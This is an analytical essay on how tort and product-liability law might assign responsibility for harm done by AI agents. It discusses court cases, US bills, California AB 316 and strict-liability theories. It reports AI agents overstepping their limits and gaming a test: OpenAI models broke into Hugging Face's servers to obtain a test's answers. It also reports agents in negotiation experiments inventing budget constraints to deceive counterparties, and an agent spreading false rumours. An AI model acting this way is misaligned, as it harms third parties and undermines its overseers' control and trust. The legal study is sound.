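*Benavides v. Tesla* (2025) went to a jury. According to 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese news report, George McGee was driving a Tesla in Florida in April 2019 with its Autopilot driver-assistance system on when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through a junction at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and badly injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

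The jury considered claims of defective design and failure to warn. The judge had already rejected the manufacturing defect claim, which fits the general pattern with software. In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and ordered it to pay about $43 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages.

IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026) reports that the trial judge refused to set the verdict aside in February 2026. Tesla has since settled other cases shortly before trial. In July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the federal appeal court to overturn the *Benavides* verdict, or at least to cap the punitive damages at three times the compensation. If calculated from $43 million, the cap would reduce the punitive damages to about $129 million. The attorneys general argue that excessive punitive damages discourage useful innovation.

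The verdict shows that a jury can hold a manufacturer partly responsible even when a human driver was plainly careless. It is weaker evidence about liability for unpredictable outputs, because the case against Tesla was largely that it let drivers use Autopilot on roads it wasn't suited to and encouraged them to trust it too much. People at Tesla made those choices, and the jury could judge the choices without deciding whether the software had behaved in a way nobody expected.

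### The AI LEAD Act and the RISE Act

Two bills introduced in the US Senate in 2025 would resolve some of this uncertainty, in opposite ways. The AI LEAD Act, from the Democrat Dick Durbin and the Republican Josh Hawley, would classify AI systems as products under federal law. Victims could sue developers for defective design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the product, or an unreasonably dangerous defect. A company that deploys a system could also be liable if it substantially modified or deliberately misused the system. The bill's definition of harm includes financial loss, which American product liability law normally excludes.

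The RISE Act, from the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers when a professional such as a doctor or lawyer uses their AI to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the model works, give professionals clear documentation of its limits and known failures, and keep that documentation up to date. A developer would lose the protection if it acted recklessly or committed deliberate misconduct.

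If a doctor used a diagnostic tool that missed a patient's tumour, the LEAD Act would let the patient sue the developer and try to show that the tool was defective. Under the RISE Act, a developer that had met the conditions would be immune, so the patient would have to sue the doctor. A doctor who had read the documentation and used the tool sensibly would not be negligent, and the patient would then recover nothing even if the tool was defective. The RISE Act would help doctors check a tool by encouraging developers to publish where it fails, but Congress could require developers to publish that information without giving them immunity in return.

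Neither bill was written for the events of July 2026. The RISE Act wouldn't cover an agent that broke into a stranger's servers, since no professional was using it to serve a client. Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks* reports that senators from both parties now want makers and users of advanced models to face civil and criminal liability when the models are misused.

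### Losses outside the rules

Even the new European rules cover only some kinds of loss. People can claim for death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm. They can also claim for damaged property, unless they used it exclusively for work, and for lost or corrupted data, unless they used the data for work at all. The old €500 deduction for property damage disappears, as Januschewsky notes. Only human beings can be victims under the Directive, and it does not cover pure economic loss (money lost without any injury or damage), or invasions of privacy or discrimination by themselves.

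| What happened | Is this kind of loss covered? |
|---|---|
| A household robot injures an infant | Yes |
| An agent cancels a boiler repair and a man falls ill | Yes |
| An agent corrupts a freelancer's laptop | The family photos are covered, the client files are not |
| An agent empties a customer's bank account | No, because the loss is purely financial |
| A chatbot falsely calls someone a fraudster | No, unless it causes a recognised illness |
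| An agent deletes a company's records | No, because the victim is a company |

A "yes" in the table means only that the victim can bring the claim, and they must still prove the defect. The "no" answers matter a great deal for AI agents because they mostly work with money, messages and business data. Hugging Face would get nothing under the Directive for the July intrusion, however defective OpenAI's models were. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), discussing a bank whose terms make customers bear the losses its AI agent causes, likewise notes that a company selling an agent under its own brand is liable without fault for injuries to people, but not for lost money.

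Product liability generally doesn't apply to the operator either. A letting agency that buys an AI agent and uses it is not its manufacturer, so a victim can sue the agency only in negligence or under some other rule. If the AI agent was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect and still did harm, the victim has no product liability claim against the manufacturer either.

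## Barring the autonomy defence and attributing the system's conduct to a firm

A victim with no product liability claim usually has to sue in negligence, where a defendant might raise the autonomy defence, arguing that the system caused the harm by itself. Since January 2026, California Civil Code section 1714.46 has barred defendants who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from asserting that it "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". Maggy Krell, a Democrat, proposed the section as Assembly Bill 316 (AB 316). LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025) records final votes of 38 to 0 in the Senate and 78 to 0 in the Assembly.

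### A defence that perhaps nobody had used

The bill's supporters worried about intervening causes. The California Assembly's *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (2025), an analysis for legislators, explains that an AI system's output may look detached from human control, so a careless developer could call it an independent force that broke the chain of causation. The Children's Advocacy Institute, which co-sponsored the bill, did not want to wait decades for judges to reject that argument. Its letter to the governor, *Request for Signature* (2025), compares the developer to the negligent owner of a dangerous dog, who can't shift the blame to the dog. It adds that an AI system has no insurance or bank account, so a victim who could blame only the system would recover nothing.

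There was little evidence that defendants were using the autonomy defence. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) found no example of it succeeding and only one attempt, *Moffatt v Air Canada*. It quoted a news report that attributed the tribunal's phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, so no defendant may ever have explicitly pleaded the defence. The Children's Advocacy Institute offered a different warning sign. When a researcher complained that a companion chatbot had encouraged suicide, its maker declined to act and described moderation as censorship of the AI's "language and thoughts".

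Opponents had three main objections. TechNet, an association of technology executives, feared that the bill would create strict liability by preventing defendants from arguing about foreseeability, careful design and user error. TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce also warned that judges might exclude any evidence about how an AI system had behaved. Chamber of Progress, another industry group, complained that legislators were restricting defences before anyone had settled when plaintiffs could sue.

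The worry about evidence was reasonable, because a carmaker might need to use its software's records to show that a hacker had sent the car a false map, and the original bill did not expressly protect its right to do so. According to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the Senate amended the bill on 2 September 2025 to address this. Under the amended bill, defendants can still raise any other affirmative defence (a reason for escaping liability that the defendant must establish), present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that another person or entity was at fault. The Children's Advocacy Institute told the governor that the Senate's amendments had removed the opposition.

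### One excuse fewer and no new duty

AB 316 does not make anyone liable. A claimant in negligence still has to prove the same elements. Lee, Ryan and colleagues (2026), in *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*, call the statute narrow and confirm that it doesn't create strict liability.

The California Assembly analysis gives the example of XYZ Corp., which makes navigation software for autonomous vehicles. To save money, XYZ skips several recommended safety protocols and doesn't properly test how the software handles construction zones. A car using the software reaches an unmarked road closure, accelerates instead of stopping and severely injures a pedestrian.

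Suppose her losses come to $1 million. Before 2026, XYZ could have admitted skipping the tests but argued that the software's "decision" to accelerate was an independent cause. If the court had accepted that, she would have received nothing. XYZ can no longer make the argument, so she wins once she proves that proper testing would have prevented the crash. Judge Posner's example of the escaped tiger suggests that many courts would have rejected the argument anyway, and the statute changes the result only in courts that would have accepted it.

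Now suppose XYZ followed every protocol and tested the software thoroughly, and the car accelerated for a reason no expert can find. The pedestrian can't show that XYZ was careless, so her negligence claim fails with or without AB 316. She might have a product liability claim if the court treats the software as a defective product, but that claim wouldn't come from AB 316.

The argument that AB 316 bars will be hard to distinguish from the ones it preserves. The California Assembly analysis describes the bill as an attempt to block the argument that an AI system acted unforeseeably, yet the final text expressly allows evidence about foreseeability. The most natural reading is that XYZ may not argue "the car chose to accelerate, so we didn't cause the crash", but may argue "no careful developer could have expected a car to do this". The same facts can support both arguments, so a competent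 lawyer will choose the permitted one.

Under AB 316, the firm whose scheduling agent broke into a competitor's server can't argue in its defence that the agent acted on its own. But it can still argue that a break-in is a different kind of harm from the double bookings it carelessly failed to check for, and it may win. A developer might also raise other defences, such as arguing that a user knowingly accepted the danger, although Chamberlain (2026), in *Risks Not Assumed*, opposes applying that doctrine to harm caused by AI.

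No published court decision seems to have applied the section yet, so its practical effect can only be predicted. The Senate's appropriations committee thought that removing a defence might encourage more lawsuits, each day in court costing about $10,500 in staff costs. The Children's Advocacy Institute predicted fewer disputes and earlier settlements. Both effects are likely to be small if hardly any defendants would have relied on the defence.

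AB 316 helps claimants least when their difficulty is proving an element of the claim rather than overcoming a defence. If a company does not know that its AI system is giving investors false information, it can defeat a claim in deceit without mentioning autonomy. The roofer injured by the scaffolding firm's automated sign has a similar problem, because no employee committed a wrong. To help the investors or the roofer, the law would have to treat the system's conduct as the firm's own.

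### Replacing employees with algorithms

The legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis has developed one way to attribute a system's conduct to a firm. In *The Extended Corporate Mind* (2020), he points out that the law defines corporate misconduct in terms of what employees do. As companies hand decisions to algorithms, he argues, they will become increasingly immune from civil and criminal liability, even if the algorithms do just as much harm.

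Suppose a lender can process applications with either human staff or software. It takes reasonable care in both cases, but its staff sometimes make careless mistakes for which it is vicariously liable:

| Yearly cost | Human staff | Software |
|---|---|---|
| Wages or running costs | $3 million | $4 million |
| Harm to customers | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| Total cost to everyone | $5 million | $6.5 million |
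| What the lender pays | $5 million | $4 million |

The software costs more to run and does more harm, but the lender saves $1 million a year by switching because the customers now bear their own losses. If the lender had to pay for the software's mistakes as it does for its employees', it would keep the staff or look for better software. Firms mostly automate to save wages, and few may be thinking about liability. But the incentive works even if nobody at the lender has noticed it, because the software looks cheaper in the accounts.

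As a remedy, Diamantis's *Employed Algorithms* (2023) proposes that a corporation "employs" an algorithm if it has substantial control over the algorithm and derives substantial benefits from it. If an employed algorithm causes harm, the corporation is liable as it would be for a human employee. Requiring both control and benefit limits the category, which might otherwise include a hosting company that has control because it can switch off the server, or every customer who benefited by getting a cheaper loan.

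The scaffolding firm easily passes both tests if it set up the automated sign and saved an engineer's wages. The company whose system sent investors false sales figures passes them too, but deceit also requires knowledge. In his 2020 article, Diamantis argues that the law should sometimes treat a corporation as knowing the information on its servers and intending the decisions of its automated systems. If the true figures were in the company's database when the false ones went out, the investors could then argue that the company knew the truth. This would close much of the attribution gap, but it has a drawback in criminal cases, where a conviction would condemn the company for a lie that no human there had told.

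### A care home's night monitor

Control is often divided. Suppose a care home replaces a night carer with an AI monitor that listens for alarms and wakes the manager when a resident needs help. After an update, the monitor mistakes a resident's call for a duplicate and silences it. She lies on the floor with a broken hip until morning. A human carer who ignored the call would have been negligent. Three firms are involved:

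| Firm | Control over the monitor | Yearly benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Care home | Sets the alarm rules and can switch it off | $90,000 saved in wages |
| Software company | Updates it and can read its logs | $12,000 in fees |
| AI laboratory | Trained the underlying model and can withdraw it | $600 in usage charges |

The software company looks like an employer, because it decides how the monitor behaves and its whole business depends on such contracts. The home benefits even more but has less control. It can't change how the monitor recognises duplicates, but it can decide what the monitor may silence and whether a person stays on duty. That control seems substantial enough. Diamantis's test doesn't require exclusive control, so both firms could employ the monitor.

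Courts have accepted shared employment. In *Viasystems v Thermal Transfer* (2005), a fitter's mate carelessly damaged a sprinkler system and flooded a factory. Two firms had been entitled to control how he worked, and the Court of Appeal in England held both vicariously liable, in equal shares. The injured resident could similarly recover from the home or the software company and leave them to settle each one's share.

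The laboratory is harder to classify. It has great power over the model but little over this monitor, and $600 a year is not a substantial benefit unless the court also counts what every other customer pays. The classification depends on whether "the algorithm" means the monitor in this home or the model behind thousands of products. The monitor seems the better choice, because employment is about doing a particular job and the laboratory would otherwise employ nearly everything built on its model. The laboratory could still be liable in negligence or product liability for a dangerous tendency in the model.

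### Three other theories of attribution

Pinchas Huberman's *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm* (2021) also extends the employer's rule to machines. The theory is limited to tort, whereas Diamantis also wants to help prosecutors. Both need an exception to the requirement that an employee first commit a wrong. A court would have to treat the monitor's silence as if it were a carer's negligence, while accepting that no one can sue the monitor.

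Ayres and Balkin rely less on the comparison with employment. They point out that when someone's state of mind can't be observed, the law already either ascribes an intention to them or applies an objective standard, and they would use both methods for AI. The law would presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule normally requires knowledge or recklessness, the test would instead be whether the people who designed, maintained or used the program behaved reasonably.

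The investors would then no longer need to prove that somebody at the company knew about the lies, only that the company was careless in letting the system write to investors unchecked. The standard of care depends on the job, so a firm that uses AI to manage clients' money as a fiduciary would owe the same high level of care as a human adviser.

The theory is less clear about a firm that behaved reasonably. Ayres and Balkin's principle that switching to an AI agent should not lower anyone's duty of care suggests that the care home should pay whenever it would have had to pay for a human carer who negligently did the same thing. But in applying their theory to libel, they compare a language model to a defectively designed product rather than a careless journalist, and make its designers liable only if they were negligent in designing or training it. On that approach, a careful software company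 would owe the injured resident nothing, so the comparison with agents helps her more than the comparison with products.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026), a white paper from Stanford's CodeX centre published in May, also draws on the law of principals and agents. It separates three questions that people often confuse: whether an AI system is a legal person, whether the law should attribute its conduct to someone, and how insurance and regulation should manage the risk. It argues that an AI system is not a legal person, but that the law should attribute its conduct to someone. A "phantom" agent has effects in the world, but the law does not recognise it as something that can be responsible.

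To decide whether a court should treat the system's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, they propose five factors:

- how far the system acted on its own initiative
- whether it kept pursuing a goal despite obstacles
- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour
- whether it worked in a risky setting or with vulnerable people

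Gervais and Nay tested some of these traits in two experiments. In 50 trials where agents faced one obstacle after another, the agents sometimes gave up but never drifted to a different goal. In 100 negotiations, the agents always reached a deal, and they consistently used tactics that nobody had suggested, including invented budget limits and cost constraints. They conclude that deception is a predictable result of letting an agent negotiate. Since principals normally bear the risk of how their agents use discretion, a firm that tells its agent to "get the best terms" should answer for the lies the agent tells.

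The experiments better support a different argument, based on the firm's own recklessness. They show that a firm can find out in advance that its agent is likely to bluff, which makes the lies foreseeable. A firm that knows of this tendency and still lets the agent write to investors unsupervised could be reckless. Gervais and Nay also make this argument, which doesn't depend on a theory about the machine's intentions because it is people at the firm who are reckless.

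The five factors may also not distinguish well enough between conduct that should be attributed to a firm and conduct that should not. Almost every capable agent acts on its own initiative, persists and is hard to explain, so three of the five will usually favour attribution. The factor about explanation does not belong in a test of intention, because conduct that nobody can explain is not more likely to be deliberate. The difficulty of explaining conduct is a better reason for making the victim's case easier to prove, which the paper also suggests. Lee and colleagues note that the factors are not yet part of any recognised legal test.

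This approach has a more basic problem in American agency law, whose standard definition makes the agent a person. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, argue against applying agency law directly to software. They instead treat it as a list of problems for engineers to prevent, such as an agent exceeding its authority. One of their solutions is to build limits into the interfaces through which programs exchange requests. If a shop's interface rejects any order above $500, the buyer's agent can't place one. Such a limit can be more reliable than the threat of dismissal is for a human employee, but a court would still have to decide who pays when a firm has left the limit out or an agent has found a way round it.

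### Acting outside the job

An employer is not normally liable for something an employee does entirely for private reasons. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) asked whether the owners of rogue AI systems would similarly claim that a system had acted outside its duties. In California, AB 316 may bar this claim because it is close to saying that the system acted autonomously. Elsewhere, courts that treated AI systems like employees would have to decide what each system's job was.

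Gervais and Nay would use a system's standing instructions to decide what falls within its job, so a broader mandate would cover more of its conduct. On this view, the July intrusion into Hugging Face probably fell within the models' work for OpenAI, because they broke in to find the answers to a test that OpenAI had set. OpenAI could reply that it had asked the models to practise breaking into its own systems, not another company's. But a human employee might have private motives for such a break-in, and nobody has suggested that the models sought the answers for anything except the test.

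### Deciding what the machine did wrong

Employers are liable only for their employees' wrongs, so any theory that treats machines like employees needs a standard for judging the machine's conduct. Without one, the firm would be liable for all harm the machine causes. AB 316 avoids this problem because the claimant only has to show what the people did wrong.

The simplest standard is to ask whether the same conduct would have been negligent in a human employee. This works well for the care home's monitor and the scaffolding sign, because courts already know what to expect from carers and engineers. It gives odder results when machines make fewer mistakes than people do, but of different kinds.

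The diagnostic tool misses 30 tumours in every 1,000 patients who have one, where competent radiologists would miss 80. Suppose the hospital would have been liable for 15 of the radiologists' 80 misses because those were careless. If any competent radiologist would have seen 10 of the tumours the tool missed, the hospital now compensates 10 patients instead of 15. But if 25 were that obvious, it compensates 25, even though the tool spared 50 patients a missed diagnosis. That could discourage a hospital from buying a tool that saves lives.

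Diamantis's accident-rate standard would protect the hospital, since the tool does better than the humans overall, but then none of the 30 patients would recover damages. The human standard seems preferable here because it makes the hospital pay for the mistakes a radiologist would notice. The hospital then has a reason to pay for a quick human check when that costs less than the claims.

Some systems do work that no human could, such as reviewing 40,000 card payments a second, so it makes little sense to ask how a reasonable employee would have done it. A court could compare the system with similar systems, or follow Ayres and Balkin and ask whether its designers and users acted reasonably. But if the court asks only about the people, the claim is again one of ordinary negligence, and the no-fault gap remains.

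### A florist and her agent

Wider attribution could also be hard on small users. Yao describes personal agents such as OpenClaw, which run on a schedule, keep information from earlier sessions and send messages for their users on services such as WhatsApp and Slack. Suppose a florist who works alone uses one to stay in touch with customers. One night it falsely tells them that a rival's flowers are infested with beetles, and the rival loses $20,000 in wedding orders.

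AB 316 applies to the florist because she "used" the agent. It is not much of a burden, because although she can't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, the rival still has to prove every element of the claim. Under Ayres and Balkin's approach, she would have to take reasonable care over what the agent published, which might mean approving each message.

Under Gervais and Nay's harsher approach, the florist would bear the risk of how the agent used its discretion, because she gave it that discretion. They justify this partly by arguing that principals are often better placed than the other side to understand the systems they use. That is true of a bank dealing with its customers, but the florist knows no more about language models than her rival does. Their paper would divide responsibility among developers, deployers, integrators and users according to what each controls. This could reduce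 her share, but the paper gives no rule for calculating the shares.

Diamantis's test might exempt her from liability. She can write the agent's instructions and disconnect it, but she can't change how it processes them, and it saves her only a few hours a week. But if she runs free software on her own computer, there may be no company with more control over the agent than she has. Exempting her would then leave the rival with nobody to sue, except perhaps a volunteer programmer.

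The law is already strict with small employers. If the florist had a human assistant who sent the same message at work, she could be vicariously liable for the libel even if she had trained the assistant well. She could also have set her agent to write drafts for her to send, while her rival had no chance to prevent the message. It is harder to justify treating a private person who asks an agent to book a gym class as an employer because, unlike the florist, that person isn't running a business or replacing staff.

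## Strict liability for keeping a dangerous thing

The law has another model for things that act by themselves, and it applies to individuals as well as businesses. Someone who keeps a tiger is liable if it mauls a visitor. The court doesn't have to treat the tiger as an employee or judge its behavior against a standard of reasonable care. The visitor only has to prove who kept the tiger and that it caused the injury.

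Strict liability for keeping a dangerous thing is the best answer to the third premise, that anything that is not a person's act is legally a natural event. A tiger is as much a part of nature as a thunderstorm, and its bite is not a person's act, yet its keeper has to pay for the injury. If a wild tiger bit someone in a forest, there would be nobody to sue. Both bites are natural, but the first happened because a person chose to keep a tiger, just as people choose to run AI systems.

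### Elephants, horses and dogs

In *Filburn v People's Palace* (1890), an elephant on show in London attacked a man. The exhibitors did not know it was dangerous, but the court held them liable because anyone who keeps an elephant does so at their own risk. In *Behrens v Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a trained elephant chased a small dog, knocked over a booth and injured the woman inside. Mr Justice Devlin thought this elephant no more dangerous than a cow, but still held the circus liable. He remarked that if someone woke to find an escaped tiger on the bed and had a heart attack, the tiger's good intentions would be irrelevant. Such a rule leaves no attribution gap, because the claimant doesn't have to prove what anyone intended or knew.

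In England, the Animals Act 1971 now makes the keeper of a dangerous species, such as tigers, liable for any damage the animal does. The keeper of a dog or a horse is liable without fault only if the animal had a dangerous characteristic that the keeper knew about. That characteristic must be unusual for the species, or usual only at particular times or in particular circumstances. American law similarly distinguishes wild animals from ordinary ones with known dangerous tendencies.

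The House of Lords read "in particular circumstances" broadly in *Mirvahedy v Henley* (2003). Something frightened a group of horses in Devon one night, and they broke out of their field. One collided with a car and badly injured the driver. The keepers had fenced the field properly, and nobody found out what had scared the horses. The court still held the keepers liable, by three votes to two, because horses are known to bolt when they panic.

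The Act doesn't cover software, but Parliament could write a similar rule for AI agents. Suppose an agent normally respects restrictions but sometimes works around them when it can't finish a task any other way, and its operator has read the developer's report about this. Under a rule like the one in *Mirvahedy*, the operator would be liable for a break-in even if it hadn't been careless, and the victim wouldn't have to explain why the agent did it. Under the Act, the last keeper of an escaped animal remains its keeper until somebody else takes it over, so a developer under a similar statute couldn't avoid liability by proving that its model had escaped.

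### Escapes from land

*Rylands v Fletcher* covers anything likely to do mischief if it escapes. OpenAI's models did escape, so the rule might seem an even better fit, but the House of Lords has narrowed it a great deal since 1868. In *Read v Lyons* (1946), a shell exploded in a munitions factory and injured an inspector, who lost because nothing had escaped from the factory. In *Cambridge Water v Eastern Counties Leather* (1993), solvent seeped through a tannery's floor and contaminated a borehole more than a mile away. The tannery won because nobody could reasonably have foreseen that kind of damage when the spills happened.

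*Transco* then confined the rule to exceptionally dangerous things and unusual uses of land. The judges also treated the rule as protecting rights in land, so it doesn't cover personal injury. Hugging Face lost data and staff time, but its land was unharmed. An English court would have to remake the rule to apply it to the July intrusion.

### Abnormally dangerous activities

American courts developed a broader rule for activities such as blasting with dynamite. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, the American Law Institute's more recent summary of the law, anyone who carries on an abnormally dangerous activity is strictly liable for the physical harm that results from it. An activity is abnormally dangerous if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not "of common usage".

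The older Restatement (Second) had six factors for a court to weigh together:

- how likely harm is
- how severe it might be
- whether reasonable care can eliminate the risk
- how common the activity is
- whether it suits the place where it happens
- whether its value to the community outweighs the danger

The newer test omits the activity's value, which helps claimants, since AI companies would have a lot to say about the value of AI.

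*Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* (Porcaro, 2026) applies this doctrine to OpenAI's break-ins. Porcaro argues that advanced models create a risk to digital infrastructure that no safeguard can fully remove, and calls the OpenAI case a perfect example.

The OpenAI incident is a rather poor example to support strict liability, because OpenAI had early warnings that it should have acted on sooner. An accident that care would have prevented doesn't show that the activity is dangerous despite all care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v American Cyanamid* (1990), a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. Judge Posner refused to hold the shipper strictly liable, because careful handling and maintenance could have prevented the leak.

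A victim could still plead negligence and strict liability together. The more convincingly the developer proved that no amount of care could have prevented the harm, the stronger the strict liability claim would look.

Porcaro also admits that the doctrine traditionally covers injuries and property damage rather than stolen data or lost money. An agent that shut down a hospital's ventilators would meet this requirement, but one that emptied a bank account probably wouldn't.

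### Pomeranians, pit bulls, foxes and wolves

Jordi Weinstock, Jonathan Zittrain and Joshua Joseph, who work together at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, have developed animal law into a way of classifying AI systems. Their "canine agentic framework" sorts systems by how dangerous they are and by how "domesticated" they are, meaning how far somebody controls them and can be held to account:

| | Somebody answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
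|---|---|---|
| **Less dangerous** | Pomeranian | Fox |
| **More dangerous** | Pit bull | Wolf |

In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf*, Weinstock explains that someone bitten by a Pomeranian can sue its owner, but has no one to sue if the animal was a wolf. He classes the Air Canada chatbot as a Pomeranian. His example of a fox is a coding agent that spread false rumours about a volunteer who had rejected its work.

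New York City's MyCity chatbot is easy to classify. It told business owners that they could take a cut of workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes it as a Pomeranian, because the risk is low and the city is clearly behind it. Tesla's Autopilot is a pit bull, since it can kill people and everyone knows who makes it. (The framework doesn't settle how to divide the blame with a driver who is looking for his phone.)

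The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face are harder to classify. Farrar presents the intrusion as a version of the wolf scenario because the models surprised their makers. But OpenAI owned the models and was running them, as it later admitted, so they were closer to a pit bull that had slipped its lead. Still, for the five days when Hugging Face didn't know whose agent had attacked it, it was effectively in the same position as someone attacked by a wolf. The rumour-spreading agent may be similar, since somebody presumably set it up and "no owner" might only mean that nobody had found the owner.

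These examples suggest that "domesticated" combines two separate questions, whether someone controls the system and whether the victim can find a responsible person. A developer may be easy to sue even after losing control of a model, while nobody may be able to trace an agent that an anonymous fraudster controls perfectly. The second question matters more for liability.

The danger a model poses also depends on what it can access. Weinstock points out that access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so the same model could pose little danger in a chat window and far more once a customer connects it to a bank account. He suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent that doesn't carry identification of its owner. That would help with agents that have no known keeper, because keeper liability is useless unless somebody can identify one.

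The framework also doesn't specify a liability rule. Someone bitten by a Pomeranian may know whom to sue and still lose, because under the Animals Act the owner of a normally gentle dog may owe nothing.

### Weil's argument about how much people do

Gabriel Weil, an American law professor, also starts with the examples of pet tigers and dynamite. He argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat the development of frontier AI as abnormally dangerous, because nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably safe. A developer that does all the standard testing and safety training will probably escape liability in negligence, even if its engineers know that the safeguards will probably fail.

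Weil illustrates the limits of negligence with a driver who runs someone over in an SUV. A court will consider whether the driver was speeding, texting or drunk, but not whether they needed such a large vehicle or whether the trip was worth the risk to other people. Economists call this the difference between care and activity levels. Negligence makes people drive carefully, but careful drivers pay nothing for the harm they still cause, so they have no financial reason to drive less. Under strict liability, they pay for that harm too.

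The same argument applies to a developer that tests its models' hacking skills in batches. Suppose it takes every reasonable precaution, and each batch still does an average of $40,000 of damage to strangers. The later batches teach it less than the earlier ones:

| Batch | Worth to the developer | Damage to strangers | Goes ahead under negligence? | Goes ahead under strict liability? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
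| 1 | $100,000 | $40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 2 | $70,000 | $40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | $50,000 | $40,000 | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | $30,000 | $40,000 | Yes | No |
| 5 | $10,000 | $40,000 | Yes | No |

If careful developers are not liable, this developer runs all five batches. They are worth $260,000 and do $200,000 of damage, for a net gain of $60,000. Under strict liability, the developer stops after three batches, which are worth $220,000 and do $120,000 of damage, for a net gain of $100,000. Strict liability also compensates the strangers, and so closes the liability gap that remains when everyone has taken reasonable care.

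### Ramakrishnan's defence of negligence

Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, compares negligence with its main rivals and prefers negligence, with some changes:

| Rule | Ramakrishnan's main objection |
|---|---|
| Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Developers would pay for all the harm their models do but earn only part of the benefit |
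| Product liability | It misses models that nobody sold, such as those a developer uses internally or a thief steals |
| Vicarious liability | There is no settled standard for calling a machine negligent |
| Negligence | It doesn't cover enough financial and emotional harm, and carelessness can be expensive to prove |

The objection to product liability is strong, because OpenAI was using its models internally in July. To fix negligence, Ramakrishnan proposes that developers owe a duty to prevent financial or emotional harm when a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, for example by defrauding a customer. He also proposes a "malfunction doctrine", under which the victim of a model that plainly malfunctioned could go to a jury without further evidence that the developer was careless.

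The malfunction doctrine would help the elderly man whose boiler repair an agent cancelled. Breaking into a booking site would be a crime if a person did it, so he could reach an American jury without hiring an expert on neural networks. The doctrine would close much of the proof gap, but it would leave the no-fault gap open because the software company could still win by proving that it had been careful. Ramakrishnan says he is mainly concerned with preventing harm and preserving benefits, not with what is fair between a victim and a developer. Someone who thinks the man should be compensated even if the company was careful will find the case for negligence less persuasive.

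Ramakrishnan rejects Weil's claim that negligence can't apply to the decision whether to carry on an activity. He cites *Bolton v Stone* (1951), in which a cricket ball hit a woman in the street. Lord Reid remarked that if people can't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they shouldn't play there at all. In the same way, a jury could find that releasing a model was careless because nobody knew how to make it safe. Courts don't question a driver's choice of route because society accepts the ordinary risks of driving, but it has not similarly accepted the release of dangerous AI. Ramakrishnan found no case over misaligned behaviour in which an AI developer had even argued that the behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

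He is probably right about large decisions. A jury could well conclude that a company should never have released a model that designs pathogens. It is much less likely to conclude that the company should have stopped after the third batch of tests, because it would have to know what each batch was worth to the company, which only the company knows. Strict liability works better here because the company does the calculation itself.

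### Common usage

A claimant who wants a court to adopt Weil's rule must show that frontier AI development is not in common usage. Weil considers this clear, because training a frontier model takes enormous computing resources and few firms can do it. Ramakrishnan replies that dangerous capabilities will spread as more developers catch up, which would make the claim harder to defend each year.

A more immediate problem is that the Restatement's commentary treats supplying electricity and gas as common, even though a single company may run the whole network, because the wires and pipes reach most people's homes. Chatbots also reach a great many homes. Weil's best response is that people at home are connected to the finished model, not to the training or the hacking tests. That works for the July intrusion, but less well for a model already released to the public.

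A legislature could avoid the question by declaring the activity abnormally dangerous. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill for American states, does this for the development, training and release of frontier models. It also bars the defence that a model acted autonomously, unexpectedly or contrary to its design. The bill goes well beyond California's AB 316, which still lets a developer argue that the harm was unforeseeable.

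### Benefits to other people

Ramakrishnan's central objection is that strict liability makes developers pay for all the harm they cause, while much of the good they do goes to other people. Suppose each batch of hacking tests also uncovers flaws in public software, which is worth $20,000 to people who pay the developer nothing. The fourth batch is now worth $50,000 in total and does $40,000 of damage, so it should go ahead. The fifth is worth only $30,000 and should not. The developer still stops after three batches under strict liability and runs all five under negligence, and either way society gains $160,000 instead of the $170,000 it would gain from four.

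Weil and the economist Steven Shavell would combine strict liability with subsidies. In this example, a government subsidy of $20,000 a batch works perfectly, because the developer then runs exactly four batches. Ramakrishnan answers that nobody could set the right subsidy for a general-purpose model, because its benefits depend on what it does in each conversation. Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is safe. If the developer must pay whenever somebody misuses such an answer, it has a reason to make the model refuse, and a general research grant doesn't remove that reason.

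This is a serious objection to strict liability for everything a model does. It is weaker against a rule limited to catastrophes, because few people benefit from a model that would attack a power grid.

A related objection is that liability would discourage innovation. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues against Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas law school, who fears that differing state rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil generally answers that liability will slow a company down only when the harm it expects to pay for begins to rival the benefits, and that the company ought to slow down at that point. This assumes that the company collects most of the benefits. Ramakrishnan points to vaccines, which are enormously valuable to society but which manufacturers have probably withdrawn or underproduced because of liability. The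 worry about small developers is easier to answer, because the model bill covers only companies that have used more than about 10²⁶ computing operations in a training run, which excludes almost every start-up.

### Misuse by third parties

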